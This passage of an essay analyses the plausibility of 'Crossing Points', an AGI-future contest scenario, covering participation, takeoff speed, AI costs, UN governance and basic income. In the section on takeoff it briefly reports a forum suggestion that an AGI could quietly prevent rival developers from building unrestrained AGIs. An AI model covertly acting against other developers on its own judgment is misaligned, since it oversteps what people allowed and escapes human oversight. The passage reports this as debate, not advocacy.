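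People can be consulted without gaining any power. Critics speak of "participation-washing", a term that *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) takes from Sloane and colleagues. It means making a show of inclusion while using people's cheap or free labour and giving them no meaningful influence. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly criticises organisations that pick the suggestions they like but keep ownership and control of the agenda. Such a consultation can be worse than none, because it makes a decision look more legitimate than it is.

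It is hard to tell how common this is. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) argues that most projects consult people briefly or in a single phase, and that experts keep control of how the problem is defined. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, 85 of which involved people in defining the problem. But it leaves out projects whose participants had no documented way to influence decisions, so it can't show how often people are consulted without having any influence. Even among the projects it includes, only 16 involved people in training a model and 9 in developing one. About half of the 131 were in North America or Europe, partly because Mushkani searched mainly in English and German.

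Supporters of participation reply that participants should have more power. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution to a change in the system or its governance, so that people can see what became of their advice and get paid for it. *The urban right to AI* proposes involving the public when a city commissions or buys a system, as well as asking for feedback once it is running.

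Buying is the most promising point because the buyer can refuse the product. A health service in Java could refuse to pay for a medical AI until older patients who speak regional languages had tried it and found that it understood them. The same patients could help decide whether to buy it at all or spend the money on nurses. Hanschke wants developers to ask that question, but a buyer can answer it more honestly than a seller.

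This gives the patients power over a contract, but not over the company that trained the underlying model or over apps people download for themselves. The activists in Crossing Points who took over SkillJump gained more power, but only after the company that owned it failed.

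## Whether such a future is plausible

Soon after the Future of Life Institute announced the contest's ground rules on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many regulars follow AI risk closely, readers began criticizing the rules in the comments. Some of their objections also apply to Crossing Points.

### Could the world look normal five years after AGI?

One commenter strongly expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive within a couple of years of AGI and bring a technological singularity, a burst of progress so fast that nobody can predict the world after it. On that view, a team writing about 2045 has to describe a world after the singularity in which the US, the EU and China are still in rough balance. The commenter concluded that no story could both follow the rules and be plausible.

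A commenter called Czynski went further, arguing that even a slow takeoff would disrupt world politics and transform most industries at once, so the rules really described "no takeoff at all". In Czynski's view, the rules suited only a world where AI advances in small steps and many developers keep pace by borrowing from each other. Czynski thought AI had not developed this way so far, because most of the big advances had come from one company, DeepMind.

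That last point has not held up. According to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the top two models on its capabilities index in November 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. But both companies are American, so their rivalry does little for the balance with China and the EU.

One of the organisers replied that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wanted a scenario that was interesting, but not too interesting. They had varied one thing at a time and kept much of the rest of the world as it was, without claiming that this was the most likely outcome. Aguirre similarly said in his FLI interview that he wanted entrants to concentrate on AI. The organiser also pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave about a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than 60 months. That forecast makes a shorter takeoff four times as likely, but a 20% chance is still plausible,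 and FLI had asked for plausible futures rather than probable ones.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who appears in the thread as Rohin, defended the rules with arithmetic. He used a common definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles in two:

1. Growth averages 9% a year during the eight-year doubling.
2. AGI arrives halfway through, which leaves four years.
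3. The economy then doubles again in two years.
4. The singularity comes after that.

At least six years therefore pass between AGI and the singularity, although the rules require only five. An author can set the story in the last year or two before the singularity.

This makes the dates plausible, but not the geopolitical calm. If AGI arrives in 2040, the two-year doubling begins in 2044 on Shah's shortest timetable, and the economy is growing by about 41% a year in 2045. If two countries start with economies of equal size and one reaches that pace a year before the other, which is still growing at 9%, the leader's economy is 29% larger after that year. Czynski's objection about geopolitics therefore still holds unless the takeoff takes much longer than Shah's minimum or the great powers' economies speed up together.

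Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested a way to satisfy the rules even after a fast takeoff. In his scenario, the AGI already has mature technology but releases it slowly because people have asked it to, and it leaves many decisions to the old governments because people want them to matter. Czynski replied that a second developer would soon build an AGI with no such restraint. Someone else thought the original AGI could quietly prevent that.

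This explanation doesn't work for Crossing Points, which has several AGIs, none of them in charge of the world. The scenario depends instead on AGI being too expensive to spread.

### Hopeful stories on "easy mode"

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, did not mind that FLI wanted happy endings, but he worried about how entrants would reach them. How well things go depends partly on facts that people can't really influence, such as the speed of takeoff or how hard it is to make an AI do what its developers intend. A writer who needs a good future will be tempted to set these to "easy mode" by assuming they are favorable.

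He compared this to preparing for COVID in January 2020 by asking people for stories in which few die and the economy barely suffers. The writers would make the virus less infectious and less deadly than it is, and masks and vaccines more effective. A government that planned from these stories might impose a lockdown harsh enough to hurt people but too weak to control the virus.

Suppose, for example, that each infected person infects three others in reality but only 1.5 in the stories. A lockdown that cuts infections by 40% would lower the stories' figure to 0.9, and the epidemic would shrink. The real figure would fall only to 1.8, so the epidemic would keep growing and the country would also bear the harms of the lockdown.

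The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A regulator that takes two years to agree on a rule might manage a ten-year takeoff but would be useless in a one-year takeoff. Anyone copying such a regulator from a hopeful story would need to know which takeoff length the author had assumed.

Kokotajlo thought a story could rely on very difficult actions, because people can still aim for them, but not on lucky facts. An organiser agreed that the interesting futures are the ones that go well because of what people do, and said FLI would consider changing the rules to emphasise this. Aguirre had similarly described the contest as a way of choosing goals for a world that won't turn out quite as anybody plans.

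Takeoff speed is not entirely like the infectiousness of a virus, which weakens the COVID analogy. Governments could slow AI down by restricting chips or halting large training runs, if they were willing to. A story can therefore fairly include a slow takeoff, provided the author says who slowed it and how.

Wagner, the finalist whose recommendations left out Crossing Points, later acknowledged in the thread that his own entry also made some things too easy. His world adopts prediction markets and other new institutions almost effortlessly, though he thought this was unlikely in reality. He also found many of the entries surprisingly pessimistic about big companies and the climate. He thought they were too optimistic about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, because they did not reflect how difficult and frightening it is.

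That criticism applies to the Crossing Points episode, because Riesen, Czech and Hanschke never discuss why the AGIs do what governments want. Heavy regulation might keep a dangerous AGI out of most people's hands, but it doesn't explain why the government's own AGI gives honest forecasts.

The objection to a balanced world without major wars is an objection to FLI, which required both. The UN consortium and the virtual war space pass Kokotajlo's test because people would have to set them up, though the war space has other problems. The team also included difficulties in daily life, where the robots create chores and the medical AI misunderstands an old man. The clearest case of easy mode is the high cost of AGI, a fact about the technology that helps keep the peace but that nobody in the story brought about.

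### Would cost keep AGI away from the public?

In the Future of Life Institute recording, the guests base their argument for scarcity on the energy that data centres use and the $100 million that ChatGPT reportedly cost to train. But a developer pays to train a model once and can spread the cost over everyone who uses it. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that OpenAI has more than a billion active users, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the number at 1.2 billion a week. Divided among a billion users, $100 million is ten cents each.

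The guests were right that building the leading systems would get much more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These figures cover serving customers as well as training. Very few organisations can spend that much, so few will be able to build an AGI, but we can infer little from this about how many people could use one.

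The cost of using AI has been falling fast. Epoch AI found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess fell 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The cost of computing power has fallen only about a sixth as fast, so most of the improvement must come from elsewhere, such as better models and software. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same trend as a fall of about 47% per quarter since 2023.

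*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats Epoch's most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question.

Prices have fallen more slowly on some benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that they fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME, a set of harder competition problems. Since the rules require AGI to exist by 2040, its price has at least five years to fall before the story begins. The table shows what an hour of AGI would cost in 2045 at two rates of decline, starting from two invented prices.

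| Cost per hour in 2040 | In 2045, if it falls 13-fold a year | In 2045, if it falls 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $2.69 | $4,115 |
| $1,000 | Less than 1 cent | $4.12 |

Ordinary people would remain unable to afford AGI only if it started out extremely expensive and then got cheaper much more slowly than AI has recently. That could happen, because the recent trend covers only a few years and is based on benchmark questions, which are much smaller tasks than predicting the effects of a tax reform. But AGI makes slow progress less likely. By definition, it can do the work of the engineers who make AI cheaper, and a government paying a million dollars an hour to run it would have an obvious reason to use it for that.

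Even so, the newest systems could remain expensive. *The Price of Progress* also finds that the cost of running frontier models, the most capable ones available, grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, although any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Governments in 2045 might therefore have that year's best AGI while everybody else uses something like the AGI of 2042. Governments would have an advantage, but the public would still have AGI, unlike in the world the team describes.

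Regulators would have trouble too, because inspectors would struggle to find AGI running in people's homes. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If that gap held, people would be running AGI at home by about 2041.

Deliberate restriction fits the story better than cost does. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at hacking, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare.

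These restrictions were brief. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos to the public, with added safeguards, and the models it had to withdraw were back on 1 July. Crossing Points requires a restriction that lasts for years and also covers open models. Such a restriction would still be a better premise than high cost, because people would have chosen it and readers could ask whether they wanted to do the same.

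### What the UN can do about AI

A lasting restriction needs somebody to enforce it, and in Crossing Points the UN consortium does this. The real UN has no comparable body. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can inform governments but not tell them what to do. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can license models or inspect data centres.

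The United States opposed even this panel. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its members in February 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the US was one of the two against. A consortium that regulated AGI would need far more cooperation from the US than a panel that writes reports does, because many of the leading developers are American.

The closest precedent for an AGI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material under agreements that countries have signed. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where the US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. An AGI agency built this way could put pressure on a small country, but it would have little power over the US or China, whose AGIs would matter most.

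The team allows ample time for its plan. Governments founded the atomic agency in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and in the story they have until 2045 to create an AI equivalent. Kokotajlo's rule allows a plan this difficult. But the episode doesn't explain what persuaded the US and China to let inspectors in, which a reader would need to know to copy the plan.

### Would a basic income work?

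When Riesen asks what expertise the guests would like others to bring, one of them says, "None of us are economists." The team had read encouraging articles about universal basic income, but she wanted economists to check whether their world was feasible. She mentions that a depression in one country affects others, and that the political and economic effects of a basic income would be hard to separate.

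The best trial for judging their idea is in rural Kenya, because it pays all the adults in a village rather than a few scattered people. The charity GiveDirectly runs the payments, and Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues reported early results in *Universal Basic Income* (2023). The researchers assigned 295 villages at random to four groups:

| Villages | What each adult gets |
|---|---|
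| 44 | About $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | About $0.75 a day for 2 years |
| 71 | One payment of about $500 |
| 100 | Nothing, for comparison |

After about two years, people who got money were not working less overall. They spent fewer hours working for wages and more on their own businesses. Villages with the 12-year income or the single payment did better at starting businesses than those with the two-year income. The 12-year and two-year groups, both paid daily, had received the same amount by then, so the promise of ten more years must have made the difference between them. A farmer can risk opening a shop when she knows she will still be able to eat if it fails.

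This is good evidence against the fear that a basic income makes people idle, at least when the payments are small and the recipients are poor. It is much weaker evidence about the effects on a whole economy, mainly because donors outside Kenya supply the money, so villagers don't pay higher taxes for it. A country that paid $12,000 a year to each of 50 million adults would need $600 billion annually, and the taxes would change how people work and invest. Prices could also change, because extra spending across a whole country may push up rents and wages everywhere, whereas a single village can buy goods from the next town.

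The recipients in Crossing Points are also in a different position from the Kenyan villagers, who could use the money to find better work. Many people in the story need it because robots have taken their jobs. The trial doesn't show what happens when there is little work to move into.

The income from that work would go to whoever owns the robots and the AI, so a government would have to tax the owners to fund a basic income. The US could try, because many of the owners are American companies. Indonesia would find it harder, because if foreign companies owned the machines that replaced Indonesian workers, much of the profit would leave the country. The family in the team's short story would then depend on an international agreement to share the profits, which neither Riesen nor his guests mention.
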